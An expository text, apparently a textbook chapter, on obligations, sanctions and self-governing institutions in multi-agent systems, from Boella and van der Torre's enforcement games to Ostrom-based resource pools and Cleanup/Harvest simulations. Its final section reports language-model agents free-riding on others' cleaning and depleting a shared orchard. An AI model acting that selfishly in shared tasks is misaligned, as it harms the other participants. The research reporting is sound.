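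Violating an obligation can create a second one. If the student has not returned the book by the deadline, the student must pay a fine to a finance agent within another week. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation because it arises only after an agent has violated another obligation. Without the obligation to pay a fine, the library model has two equilibria, one in which the student returns the book on time and one in which the student does not. Adding it leaves only the first, provided that the student cares more about avoiding a fine than about anything else.

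Contrary-to-duty obligations are easy to program wrongly. If the designer leaves out the condition that the book is overdue, the student has to pay the fine even for a book returned on time. If the duty to return the book lapses at the deadline, the designer must add an obligation to return overdue books, or the student could pay the fine and keep the book. The student may also refuse to pay, so the last step in such a chain has to be something the library can do without the student's help, such as cancelling the student's card.

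### The authority as a player

Boella and van der Torre define an obligation by what an agent believes about whoever enforces it. In their definition, a user has an obligation to the provider to do x under a certain condition if the user believes that:

1. When the condition holds, the provider wants the user to do x.
2. If the user then fails to do x, the provider wants to count this as a violation.
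3. Other things being equal, the provider would rather not count anything as a violation.
4. If the provider counts something as a violation, it wants to impose the sanction.
5. Other things being equal, the provider would rather not impose the sanction.
6. The user does not want to receive the sanction.

The third and fifth clauses keep the provider from prosecuting users at random. The sixth ensures that the user would want to avoid the sanction.

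The provider may be a simple program with no wishes. Boella and van der Torre follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics* (2005) sums up the approach by equating the wishes of the normative system with the agent's commands. An agent that reasons this way can also find ways to violate a norm without being punished.

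The game has three moves. First, the user acts. Next, the provider observes what it can of the result and decides whether to count the action as a violation and whether to impose a sanction. Finally, the authority decides whether the provider's decision broke a community rule. The user therefore has to predict what the provider will see and how it will respond, which partly depends on what the provider expects from the authority. The provider has to predict the user's action earlier, when it decides how severe to make the sanction. After the user acts, the provider has to find out what the action was rather than predict it.

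In the simplest example, the user must make an effort to fulfil the obligation. It would rather not, but it minds the sanction more.

| User's choice | Provider's best response | What the user has to put up with |
|---|---|---|
| Make the effort | Do nothing | The effort |
| Make no effort | Count a violation and impose the sanction | The sanction |

The user predicts both responses and makes the effort. But if the provider's reluctance to punish outweighs its wish to prosecute, the user can predict this too and will do nothing. For a user that cares only about its own desires, the obligation is effective only if the user expects the provider to notice a violation, treat it as one and impose the sanction, and if the user minds the sanction more than the effort.

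The authority can change the provider's response. In another example, the provider's own rule forbids a user to download a file, but a community policy entitles the user to it. If the provider punishes the download, the authority will treat the punishment as a violation. The provider would rather avoid this than enforce its own rule, so it allows the download. But if it believes the user is a hacker who will damage its system, its priorities lead it to defy the authority and accept the consequences.

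An authority can also require providers to forbid something. Boella and van der Torre argue that a provider should not be able to satisfy such a policy just by announcing a rule. It has to treat the forbidden behaviour as a violation and punish it, since others can observe what the provider does but not its goals. This works like Axelrod's metanorm, except that one particular agent, the authority, is responsible for punishing lax enforcers. But nobody watches the authority. If it stops checking, providers that dislike punishing will stop doing so, and users will soon be able to break the rules without being punished.

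### Selfish and respectful agents

Two agents with the same obligation and the same desires may still behave differently, because they rank them differently. Boella and van der Torre contrast a respectful agent, which always tries to fulfil the goals of the normative system, with a selfish one, which puts its own goals first. In the library, different rankings would lead to these choices:

| What the student ranks highest | No fine expected | Fine expected |
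|---|---|---|
| Meeting the obligation | Return on time | Return on time |
| Avoiding a fine | Keep the book | Return on time |
| Keeping the book | Keep the book | Keep the book and pay |

The threat of a fine affects only the second student. The first would comply without it, and the third ignores it. A library that observes only students who expect a fine can't tell the first two apart, because both comply.

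Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, distinguishes a wider range of strategies, including social, fearful, greedy, rebellious, opportunistic and imitative ones. Lopez y Lopez argues that agents in an open society need to decide for themselves, because norms change often and other members are unpredictable.

A fixed ranking is crude, however, because it ignores the size of the fine. A student that always ranks avoiding a fine above keeping the book will give up the book to save a penny, and one with the opposite ranking will keep it even if the fine is a thousand pounds. An agent that responds to the size of the fine needs numerical values instead of a ranking.

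### When compliance pays

Suppose complying costs an agent c, a violation carries a penalty f, and the agent expects to receive the penalty with probability d if it violates the obligation. An agent that cares only about its own average payoff complies if

c < d × f

If complying costs 5 and the fine is 20, the agent complies only if it expects that violating the obligation would lead to a fine more than 25 per cent of the time. In Boella and van der Torre's game, this probability covers every step from the violation to the payment of the fine. If the enforcer notices 60 per cent of violations, counts 80 per cent of those as violations, and collects the fine in half of these cases, the probability is only 24 per cent, so the agent will violate the obligation even though the enforcer notices most violations.

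The enforcer may also punish agents that have complied. If w is the probability of such a wrongful penalty, the agent complies only if

c < (d − w) × f

With w at 10 per cent, d must now exceed 35 per cent. If an enforcer is as likely to fine the innocent as the guilty, no fine is large enough to deter anyone. Roughly the same thing happened on the food grid when one cheater gave its whole group a bad reputation.

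A larger fine can make up for some errors, but it also costs complying agents more when they are fined by mistake. With d at 30 per cent and w at 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed 25 before complying is cheaper than violating. A complying agent then pays more than 2.5 in wrongful fines on average, in addition to the 5 that compliance costs. If membership is worth less to the agent than this total, it will do better to leave.

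Enforcers have costs too. Suppose that in a group of 100 agents, each violation harms the others by 12, and making everyone comply requires inspecting 30 agents at random. Compliance then costs the group 500 and prevents harm of 1,200, a net gain of 700, so the inspections are worthwhile if each costs less than about 23.

But an inspector that cares only about its own payoff may not carry out inspections. Suppose an inspection costs it 2 and it keeps any fine of 20 that it collects. It gains from inspecting only if more than 10 per cent of agents violate the obligation. If everyone complies, the inspector stops, and agents start to commit violations again. In the only equilibrium, about 10 per cent of agents violate the obligation and the inspector checks 25 per cent of all agents.

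Doubling the fine to 40 would halve both figures. But if the authority keeps the money from fines and pays the inspector a fixed bounty of 20, doubling the fine reduces inspections but not violations, because 10 per cent of agents must still violate the obligation before the bounties cover the cost of inspecting. To get full compliance, the authority has to make inspection itself an obligation, or pay for it whether or not the inspector finds a violation.

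All these calculations assume that the agent has a payoff to maximize, which the purchasing agent in the previous section may not have.

### Obligations that conflict

Sometimes an agent can't meet all its obligations. Suppose a provider has promised to run two jobs by noon but has time for only one. The fine for missing the first job is 20, with a 50 per cent chance of paying it. For the second it is 12, with a 90 per cent chance. If the jobs cost the same to run, a selfish provider will skip the first, because it expects to lose 10 that way instead of 10.8. The promise it breaks has the larger fine and may well matter more to others.

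Each obligation that an agent can meet or break doubles the number of combinations it has to compare, so 30 obligations give about a billion. In a talk summarized by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2012) in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Natasha Alechina argued that agents can't practically search for the choice that minimizes sanctions or maximizes utility, because the computation needed grows exponentially. This is a reason to use simple priorities, even though they are crude.

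Priorities also settle conflicts in the library model. The student wants to keep the book for two weeks and to avoid a fine, so each of two outcomes seems better than the other in one respect. Oren and colleagues add a preference about preferences, which removes one side of each such contradiction. They admit this is crude, because it ranks whole courses of events rather than the goals and norms behind them.

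Conflicts between rules can also harm agents that did not create them. In one of Boella and van der Torre's examples, a provider forbids access to a resource except in certain circumstances, but the authority requires it to forbid access in all circumstances. The provider cares more about staying out of trouble with the authority, so it punishes a user for something its own rule permits. The user wants access so much that it accepts the punishment. A more cautious user who had read only the provider's rule would have had no warning of the punishment.

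If an agent had two obligations and could not have met both, punishing it for breaking one will not make it choose better next time, except perhaps by discouraging it from promising too much. To take this into account, an enforcer has to check why an agent broke an obligation before deciding how to respond.

### Choosing a sanction

In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues want enforcers to have this discretion. They criticize earlier systems for attaching a fixed penalty to each norm or allowing only one type of sanction. They classify sanctions along six dimensions, which they illustrate with an electricity market.

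| Dimension | Possibilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punish, reward, incapacitate, guide or enable | A regulator bars a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | A regulator fines a supplier; customers criticize a broker |
| Locus | Directed at oneself or at others | A seller blames herself; her partners demand compensation |
| Mode | Direct or indirect | A fine; gossip that drives away future partners |
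| Polarity | Positive or negative | Praise; a penalty |
| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable | Thanking a partner; quietly trusting a partner less |

The type of sanction affects whether it can deter. The regulator in this market can fine a supplier between 1 and 5 per cent of its monthly profit for an interruption. If preventing the interruption would cost more than 5 per cent of that profit, the fine alone will never make prevention worthwhile, even if the regulator catches every failure. An unnoticeable sanction, such as gossip that loses a seller business, may not change her behaviour because she may not connect the loss with what she did. The gossip still protects others from dealing with her.

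Incapacitation, like regimentation, makes a violation impossible, but only for a limited time. For example, a broker can't break new contracts while it is suspended, because it can't sign any.

Nardin and colleagues also describe how an enforcer gets from a violation to a sanction. They divide the work into five roles, which one agent can combine or several can share:

1. A detector observes an action and checks whether it violates or complies with a norm.
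2. An evaluator decides whether to respond, and how.
3. An executor carries out the sanction.
4. A controller records it and watches whether it has the intended effect.
5. A legislator changes the norms or sanctions if they are not working.

The evaluator consults one store of official norms and their sanctions, and another of past violations and what happened afterwards. The two may differ, for instance if the rules provide for a fine that nobody ever imposes.

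In one case, three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, agree to sell solar power together while they are on holiday. A broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour if they supply at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month, and 2 cents otherwise. Each promises 350 kilowatt-hours. Mary has neglected to service her panels, and they break down. If her panels produce nothing, John and Joseph each earn $7 instead of $17.50.

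John has had good experiences with Mary and decides to overlook the failure. Joseph has no history with her, so he looks at how others usually respond and tells people she is an unreliable partner. He then checks whether this stops others from working with her, and adjusts his opinion of how well such warnings work.

John's leniency reduces wrongful or pointless punishment, but an agent that can predict it may exploit it. If an enforcer always forgives a first failure, an agent with a clean record can violate the norm once without penalty. One compromise is to start with a mild penalty and increase it for repeated violations, as in the resource pool of the next section. A designer can also give the evaluator no discretion at all, as with the automated sanctions in the later section on collusion. This makes the response easy to predict, but the evaluator cannot excuse any violation.

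### Is a fine just a price?

A sceptic could object that this makes the word "obligation" superfluous. If an agent complies only when c is less than d × f, then an obligation with a fine of 20 and a 25 per cent chance of detection is just an expected price of 5 for not complying. On this view, a student who returns a book a week late and pays the fine has paid for an extra week's loan.

The objection is correct for a purely selfish agent that faces a fixed fine and no other consequences, since such an agent would behave the same way under either description. This is not always bad. If a violation harms others by 12 and the enforcer catches 30 per cent of violations, a fine of 40 makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. An agent that can comply at a cost of 5 will do so, but one for which compliance would cost 50 in an emergency will violate the obligation and pay, which leaves the group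 as a whole better off than if it had complied.

A fine differs from a price, however, in what the enforcer wants. In Boella and van der Torre's definition, the provider wants the user to do x and would prefer to have no violations to punish. If many students kept their books and paid the fine, a library that wanted its books back would raise the fine or suspend borrowers, whereas a shop charging for the books would welcome the extra income. An agent that treats the current fine as a permanent price will fail to predict the library's response.

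The definition also separates counting an action as a violation from imposing a sanction. Even if nobody collects a fine, other agents may use a record of violations to choose their partners, and a higher authority may use it to judge the enforcer.

Some agents may also respond to the norm itself. Nardin and colleagues report a simulation by Andrighetto and Villatoro that compared only penalizing violators with penalizing them and also telling them that they had broken a norm that mattered to the group. The second approach led to more compliance. The added message could not affect an agent that considers only its payoff, so the result applies only to agents that can come to care about norms. Oren and colleagues suggest that an agent may meet an obligation to a friend because it cares about the friend's preferences, but they leave this out of their model.

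### Negotiating a norm

The obligations discussed so far come from a library, a provider or an authority. *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) describes how agents could create their own. They note that a single legislator is vulnerable to attack or fraud, and that spontaneous conventions form slowly and are hard to change. Their alternative, the social delegation cycle, has three steps.

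The agents first negotiate a common goal based on their individual desires. They may not propose a goal that gives one side's desires complete priority over another's. They then negotiate a norm, which sets an obligation for each agent and sanctions or rewards. It must be possible for everyone to meet these obligations without violating any norm, and doing so must achieve the group's goal. The sanctions must be things the agents dislike.

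Third, each agent decides whether to accept the norm. It accepts if the norm fulfils a desire that would otherwise go unfulfilled, and if it expects that compliance will be the best choice for every other agent as long as the rest comply. An agent therefore won't accept a norm that would help it if everyone obeyed but that others have good reason to break.

In the running example, the agents want five tasks done. Agents of the first type can do tasks 1, 2 and 3, the second type 2, 3 and 4, and the third type 3, 4 and 5. No agent wants to do any work, but each cares more about getting done the tasks it can't do itself. One representative of each type negotiates.

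| Proposal | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the first agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Tasks 3, 4 and 5 | The third agent rejects it |
| By the second agent | Task 1 | Tasks 2 and 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | All accept |

The first agent does only one task under either proposal, although it could also have taken on task 2 or 3. The rules for norms do not require an equal division of work, although the rules for goals require some fairness. An agent may accept a poor share because failing to agree would be worse. Agents can also anticipate how the others will respond to each proposal, but only if they know one another's desires and the number of rounds is limited.

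The agreement includes sanctions because agents could otherwise free-ride. Most agents of a given type must help with a task, but not all, so any one agent can stay idle without stopping the work. A sanction for idleness removes the temptation to do so.

Boella and van der Torre add that a norm is really effective only if agents respect it because they accept it, not just because they fear sanctions. Negotiation may help with this, since each agent can see which of its own desires the norm serves. But they don't show how to make the sanctions credible. They assume that violations lead to sanctions automatically, whereas in a real group somebody would have to inspect and punish, and the members would have to agree on who does this and how to pay for it.

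## A resource pool governed by its members' own rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how human communities that share a pasture or an irrigation canal settle who inspects, who punishes and who pays for this. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turns her findings into rules for software agents that share a pool of resources.

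### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, examined common-pool resources that their users had managed for a long time without dividing them into private property or handing them to a central authority. The cases include mountain meadows and forests in the Swiss village of Törbel and three Japanese villages, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Other communities also made rules, but their institutions did not last. Ostrom identified eight features of the lasting ones:

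1. Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource, and what the resource includes.
2. Fit: the rules about taking and contributing suit local conditions.
3. Participation: those affected by the rules help to choose and change them.
4. Monitoring: members, or monitors accountable to them, watch the resource and its users.
5. Graduated sanctions: a first or minor violation brings a mild penalty, and repeated or serious ones bring harsher penalties.
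6. Dispute resolution: members can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply.
7. Autonomy: outside authorities respect the group's right to make its own rules.
8. Nesting: large systems consist of smaller self-governing ones, in layers.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) analysed 91 later studies. They found the principles well supported but split three of them in two. Most of this evidence comes from communities that chose their own rules, so a principle could accompany success without causing it.

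Other researchers have studied single mechanisms. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* reports that community monitoring reduced the use of shared resources in a project across six countries. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) describes laboratory experiments in which participants took less from a shared resource and earned more when they could talk to one another, even though their promises were not binding.

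### One round of the game

Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, describe the agents' problem as a game. The agents could be households that share solar power or computers that share processing time. In each round, every agent:

1. learns how much of the resource it has (g) and how much it needs (q), which is always more;
2. states a demand (d);
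3. contributes an amount (p) to the pool;
4. receives an allocation (r) from the agent in charge, called the head;
5. takes an amount (r′) from the pool.

An agent can cheat by demanding more than it needs, by withholding some of what it has, or by taking more than its allocation. Nobody else can see what an agent has or needs, so a monitor can only catch agents that take too much.

An agent ends the round with R units, which consist of what it took and what it withheld:

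R = r′ + (g − p)

Its utility U depends on whether R covers its need:

U = a × q + b × (R − q), if R is at least q

U = a × R − c × (q − R), if R is less than q

Here a is the value of a unit the agent needs, b is the value of a surplus unit, and c is the harm from each unit it lacks. In their lecture course *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) assume that a > c > b.

Suppose ten agents each have 0.4 units and need 0.6, and the head divides the pool equally. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 2, the results are:

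| What the agents do | Utility of a withholder | Utility of a contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute everything | – | 1.20 | 12.0 |
| One withholds everything | 2.56 | 0.96 | 11.2 |
| All withhold everything | 1.20 | – | 12.0 |

A lone free-rider more than doubles its utility. But unlike in the public goods game of the first section, contributions to this pool do not grow, so the total is the same whether everyone contributes or nobody does. The benefit of pooling is that agents can take turns. An agent on its own never has the 0.6 units it needs, while a pool of 4 units can fully supply six agents per round. This matters if, for example, a computing job can't run on less than 0.6 units.

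The utility formula does not capture this benefit, because a unit is worth the same to every agent that is still short. Pitt and colleagues track it separately as satisfaction, which rises when an agent's allocation meets its demand and falls when it doesn't. An agent whose satisfaction stays low for several rounds leaves the group.

The 2012 experiments use a simpler version, in which the pool refills from outside, like a reservoir. The agents contribute nothing, so they can cheat only by taking too much.

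### From principles to rules

To write Ostrom's principles as rules for software, Pitt and colleagues distinguish between what an agent can physically do, what it may or must do, and what it has the power to do. Power here means the ability to act with official effect. For example, a registrar can marry a couple by declaring them married, but a guest who says the same words cannot.

Powers belong to roles. A gatekeeper admits and excludes members, a monitor reports violations, and the head allocates resources, counts votes and imposes sanctions. The principle of boundaries then becomes a set of rules such as these:

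- A non-member has the power to apply for membership.
- The gatekeeper has the power to admit applicants that meet fixed criteria or, under another setting, any applicant it chooses.
- A member has the power to demand resources once per round, unless it is under a sanction.
- The gatekeeper has the power to exclude any member or, under another setting, any member that the others have voted to exclude.
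- The gatekeeper has permission to exclude a member only when that member's sanctions have reached a set level.

The head is also obliged to grant valid demands according to the current allocation method. These rules regiment demands, since a demand from an outsider has no effect. But an outsider can still physically take from the pool, and the institution can only try to detect and punish this.

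Graduated sanctions require a record of past behaviour. Pitt and colleagues write their rules in the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at a given time from earlier events. Suppose a member demands 60 units at time 14, the head allocates 40 at time 15, the member takes 60 anyway at time 16, and the monitor reports it at time 17.

The report raises the member's count of offences from 0 to 1. The head then has the power to set the member's sanction level to 1, which removes the member's power to make demands. The head can later reset the level to 0, but the offence stays on record. A second offence allows the head to set the level to 2. If level 2 is the institution's threshold for exclusion, the gatekeeper may exclude the member. The member can appeal against a sanction, and if the head accepts the appeal, the sanction level and the count of offences both fall by one.

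### Switching on the principles

The simulation has 100 members and 20 outsiders. The pool holds up to 10,000 units, and members together want about 4,500 per step. The refill rate changes every 50 steps, and in lean periods it is 3,500 units per step or less. A full pool would then run out within ten steps if members took all they wanted.

The head allocates resources either by queue, which meets each demand in full until the supply runs out, or by ration, which limits each member to an equal share. When the principle of participation is switched on, members vote on the method at every step. They typically choose the queue if the pool is more than three quarters full, and rationing otherwise. When the principle is switched off, an outside party applies the same test, but only every 50 steps.

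An institution fails when its pool is empty or it has no members left. Pitt and colleagues ran 100 trials of up to 500 steps for each condition. They measured welfare as the total agents took from the pool over the institution's lifetime, excluding resources used for monitoring. The theoretical maximum was about 2,002,000 units.

In the first experiment, every member obeyed the rules, but half the outsiders stole from the pool.

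| Principles switched on | Outcome | Welfare, thousands of units |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, closely watched | All failed around step 140 | 597 |
| Boundaries, lightly watched, and fit | All failed around step 140 | 602 |
| Boundaries, closely watched, and fit | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| The same, with participation | All lasted 500 steps | 1,993 |

Participation made the largest difference, but voting may have had little to do with it, because the members also reconsidered the method 50 times as often as the outside party did. A central controller that checked the pool at every step might have done just as well.

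In the second experiment, half the members were also willing to take up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and 5 per cent of members took the wrong amount by mistake.

| Principles switched on | Outcome | Welfare, thousands of units |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, fit and participation | Four fifths failed before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
| The same, with monitoring | Very few failed, but far more than 50 members were expelled | 1,000 |
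| The same, with graduated sanctions | None failed | 1,537 |
| The same, with appeals | Very few failed, and more members stayed | 1,581 |

Without graduated sanctions, the gatekeeper expelled members after one reported offence. Only 50 members were cheaters, so many of those it expelled had made honest mistakes. The pool recovered partly because few members remained to draw on it.

With graduated sanctions, a member could not make demands for 5 steps after its first offence, 10 after its second and 15 after its third, and was expelled only after a fourth. This gave cheaters time to reform and protected most members who had made mistakes. Appeals succeeded if nobody had reported the member in the previous 30 steps. Some deliberate cheaters won their appeals too, which made them less likely to reform and probably explains the few failures.

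### What monitoring costs

Each check on a member uses 50 units from the pool, as much as a member requests on average. Checking 10 per cent of the members therefore uses 500 units per step, while checking 1 per cent uses 50. Taking these units from the pool spreads the burden over all members, so nobody can free-ride on another member's monitoring, but it leaves fewer units for the members to receive.

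Pitt and colleagues compared the two rates without graduated sanctions, appeals or honest mistakes. Welfare is again in thousands of units.

| Members checked per step | All members comply | Half the members cheat |
|---|---|---|
| None | None failed; welfare 1,987 | All failed before step 160; welfare 606 |
| 1 per cent | Very few failed; welfare 1,829 | Almost 95% failed before step 175, the rest before step 410; welfare 734 |
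| 10 per cent | All failed before step 150; welfare 405 | 30% failed before step 175, none later; welfare 1,306 |

A cheater takes at most about 10 extra units on an average request, so a check uses at least five times as many units as the theft it might uncover. Monitoring is worthwhile only if it prevents later thefts by expelling or reforming cheaters. If checks are random, a given member has a 40 per cent chance of being checked at least once over 50 steps at the lower rate, and a more than 99 per cent chance at the higher rate.

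The agents in these experiments don't calculate whether they would gain by cheating, but we can. Under graduated sanctions, a member loses five steps of demands, or about 225 units, for a first offence. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 22.5 units, more than the 10 it could gain by cheating. At 1 per cent, the expected penalty is only 2.25 units, so a selfish member would cheat. If we ignore the harsher penalties for later offences, the institution would have to check about 4.4 per cent of members per step to deter selfish members. Immediate expulsion could deter them with far fewer checks, but it would also expel members for honest mistakes.

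In a later experiment, summarized in Pitt and colleagues' 2013 paper, the institution itself adjusted the rate of checks. A member that found too little left in the pool could report a violation, and the head could then order more checks. After several rounds without a report, the head could reduce them. The rate needed an upper limit because the agents would otherwise have spent the whole pool on monitoring when cheating was frequent. The researchers concluded that excessive monitoring and overly strict sanctions can wreck such a system as easily as cheating can.

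### Are the principles necessary and sufficient?

The 2012 experiments by Pitt and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that Ostrom's principles are necessary and sufficient for institutions of this kind to last. When all members complied, three principles were enough, and adding heavy monitoring made every institution fail. When half the members cheated and some made mistakes, no institution failed under five principles, but a few failed under all six. Appeals kept more members in the group and slightly raised welfare, but institutions could survive without them.

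Whether the principles were sufficient also depended on how the designer set them up. Pitt and colleagues acknowledge that no single monitoring rate suits every population. Because they always added the principles in the same order, we don't know, for example, whether graduated sanctions would have worked without participation.

The comparison left out autonomy and nesting because the simulation has only one institution and no outside authority that could interfere. Pitt and Mertzani illustrate why nesting matters with rice farming in Bali. Scarce water is a reason for farmers to plant at different times, but planting at the same time helps control pests. Water temples coordinated planting among groups of farms, at a scale between a single irrigation community and the whole catchment, and this produced the highest yields.

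The program allows agents to become more compliant after a sanction, so the benefit of giving them another chance depends partly on that assumption. A simulation like this can show that a set of rules works for agents that respond in a certain way, but not that other agents will respond that way.

The same is true of an earlier experiment in which agents did contribute to the pool. In *Coordination, Conventions and the Self-organisation of Sustainable Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2011), 22 agents formed three groups and elected gatekeepers and monitors. Each member had to contribute at least the group's average from the previous round. Even when agents initially complied only 20 per cent of the time, groups eventually formed in which nearly everyone complied. But the agents were programmed to follow the majority. If at least half the group complied in one round, every member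 became more likely to comply in the next, and otherwise less likely. By excluding violators, a group could bring compliance among its remaining members up to at least half, which then made them more likely to comply in later rounds.

In their 2024 lectures, Pitt and Mertzani describe the 2012 result more cautiously. They say that the more principles the researchers included, the more likely the institution was to keep its members and sustain the resource.

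### Dividing the pool fairly

A pool can last a long time while some members get very little. People who help make the rules may insist on fair ones. Pitt and Diaconescu point out in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources* that a designer can't expect this of software agents with no concept of fairness. Pitt's group therefore added a method based on the work of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued that no single standard, such as equality or need, is enough for a fair distribution.

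The method ranks members separately by several claims, including their needs, their past contributions and their service as head. The head adds up the points each member gets from these rankings and serves the members with the highest totals first. The table adapts an example from Pitt and Mertzani with three members and three equally weighted claims.

| Claim | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
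| Need | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Past contributions | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Service as head | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

C is served first, then B, then A, until the pool runs out. After each round, the members vote on how much weight each claim should have in the next.

In simulations of the game with contributions, only groups that used this method with self-chosen weights both lasted and benefited their compliant members. Rationing, random allocation and fixed weights all did worse. Shares were often very unequal in a single round, because some members received their full demand and others nothing, but they became much more equal over many rounds. The advantage for compliant members is partly built in, because a record of compliance is one of the claims that move a member up the queue.

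### Could agents capture the rules?

The agents in these experiments don't try to take over the institution, though the rules would give them opportunities. In the 2012 version, the head keeps its position throughout. It counts the votes, imposes sanctions and hears appeals against them, although the 2013 paper lists the maxim that nobody should judge their own case among the traditional principles of natural justice. The head is obliged to announce the true result of a vote, but the experiments include no penalty for announcing a false one. The monitor, too, is always honest and accurate.

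A majority could also abuse its votes. In the example above, each member prefers the claims that rank it highest. When the three vote on the weights, they give more weight to service as head and less to need. This helps C, who is already first in the queue, and hurts A, who is last. Such votes still led to fairly equal shares in the simulations, perhaps because the rankings change as members receive resources, but strategic voters might do more damage.

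Exclusion is more dangerous because, if it depends on a vote, the gatekeeper has the power to exclude anyone the majority votes against, even a member that has done nothing wrong. The gatekeeper would lack permission to do so, but the exclusion would still take effect. If 51 members voted out the other 49 when the pool held 3,500 units, the ration would rise from 35 units to almost 69, more than enough to cover an average demand. Pitt and colleagues mention that a member could appeal against such an exclusion, or the others could remove the official responsible, but they leave both remedies out of their experiments.

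A designer could close this gap by making the power to exclude, not just the permission, depend on the member's sanction level. But the institution can change the threshold for exclusion. The current rules permit the gatekeeper to exclude a member whose sanction level equals the threshold, so if the threshold were lowered to zero, the gatekeeper could exclude members with a clean record. To protect a minority, the designer would have to make some rules unchangeable by ordinary vote, and the group would lose part of its self-government. This is harder if agents can write new laws, as the language models in a later section do, because the designer can't list in advance everything they might propose.

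## Learning agents in the Cleanup and Harvest games

The researchers programmed the members of Pitt's resource pool to change their level of compliance. Agents can also learn how to behave by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. An agent starts by acting roughly at random, and a training algorithm then makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested such agents in two games that many researchers have used since. In both, five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and earn one point for each apple they collect. Each agent sees only the part of the grid around it.

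### The rules

Cleanup models a public good. Apples grow in an orchard that gets its water from a river some distance away, and waste builds up in the river. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and stop growing once it covers 40 per cent of the river. Each game starts just past this point, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. An agent that cleans has to leave the orchard and earns nothing for the work. It also has to keep coming back, since a new piece of waste appears every two steps on average.

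Harvest is about a common-pool resource. An apple that an agent has eaten can grow back only if there are other apples close by.

| Apples within two steps of the empty spot | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| One | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| Two | 2% | 50 steps |
| Three or more | 5% | 20 steps |

An agent that takes the last apple in a patch therefore destroys the patch for the rest of the game.

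In both games, an agent can also fine another by hitting it with a beam. The punisher loses 1 point and the target loses 50, so the group has to collect 51 apples to make up for a single fine.

### Why selfish learners do badly

When Hughes and colleagues trained each agent only on its own points, the groups did badly in both games, partly because individual and group interests conflict. In Cleanup, an agent earns more by staying in the orchard as long as others clean the river, and in Harvest, an apple it leaves on the tree may go to another agent.

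The delay between an action and its consequences makes the problem worse. An agent that strips a patch gets its points at once, but the shortage comes much later, after many other actions by itself and others. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is called credit assignment, and it is hard for learning algorithms over long periods. So even an agent that would benefit from restraint may never learn that it would.

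In an earlier version of Harvest, the beam temporarily removed its target from the game instead of fining it. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes three phases of learning in that version. The agents first explored, then stripped the orchard of apples, and finally learned to remove their rivals with the beam. This left few enough harvesters for the apples to regrow, although no agent had learned to limit its own harvesting.

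### Language models in the same games

Language models can reason about such a dilemma without first playing thousands of games. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, where agents also had to discover hidden rules, such as which combinations of tools remove which kind of waste. Five copies of a model played five trials in the same world, and they could keep notes between trials but not talk to one another.

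In Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning over the trials for nearly every model. This was partly a sensible division of labour, since the teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both their cleaning and their earnings high. But the teams of GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned and earned less in later trials. Some agents wrote in their notes that they could rely on others to clean.

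In Harvest, every team emptied the orchard in every trial. Claude's teams made it last longest by waiting for apples to regrow. But from the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents concluded that the other agents would take any apples they left, even though the others were copies of the same model.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models on one team. In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning after noticing that another agent never did. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude gave up restraint, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did for the other models. One agent can clean the river for everyone, but the other four can eat any apples it leaves on the tree.

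Each model played only three versions of each game, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. But the failure in Harvest is clear because no team avoided it.

### Agents that dislike inequality

Hughes and colleagues tried to solve both games by changing what the agents value. They borrowed a formula from behavioural economics, in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. For an agent i in a group of N, the formula is:

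U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>, 0)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the agent's own reward, and each sum runs over the other agents j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of the agent, and the second how far it is ahead of them. The number α measures the agent's dislike of being behind, and β its dislike of being ahead, which are crude versions of envy and guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

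Suppose one agent cleans and collects 2 apples, while the other four collect 10 each. An envious cleaner has a utility of 2 − 5 × 8 = −38. A guilty harvester is 8 apples ahead of the cleaner and level with the other three harvesters, so its utility is 10 − 0.05 × 8/4 = 9.9.

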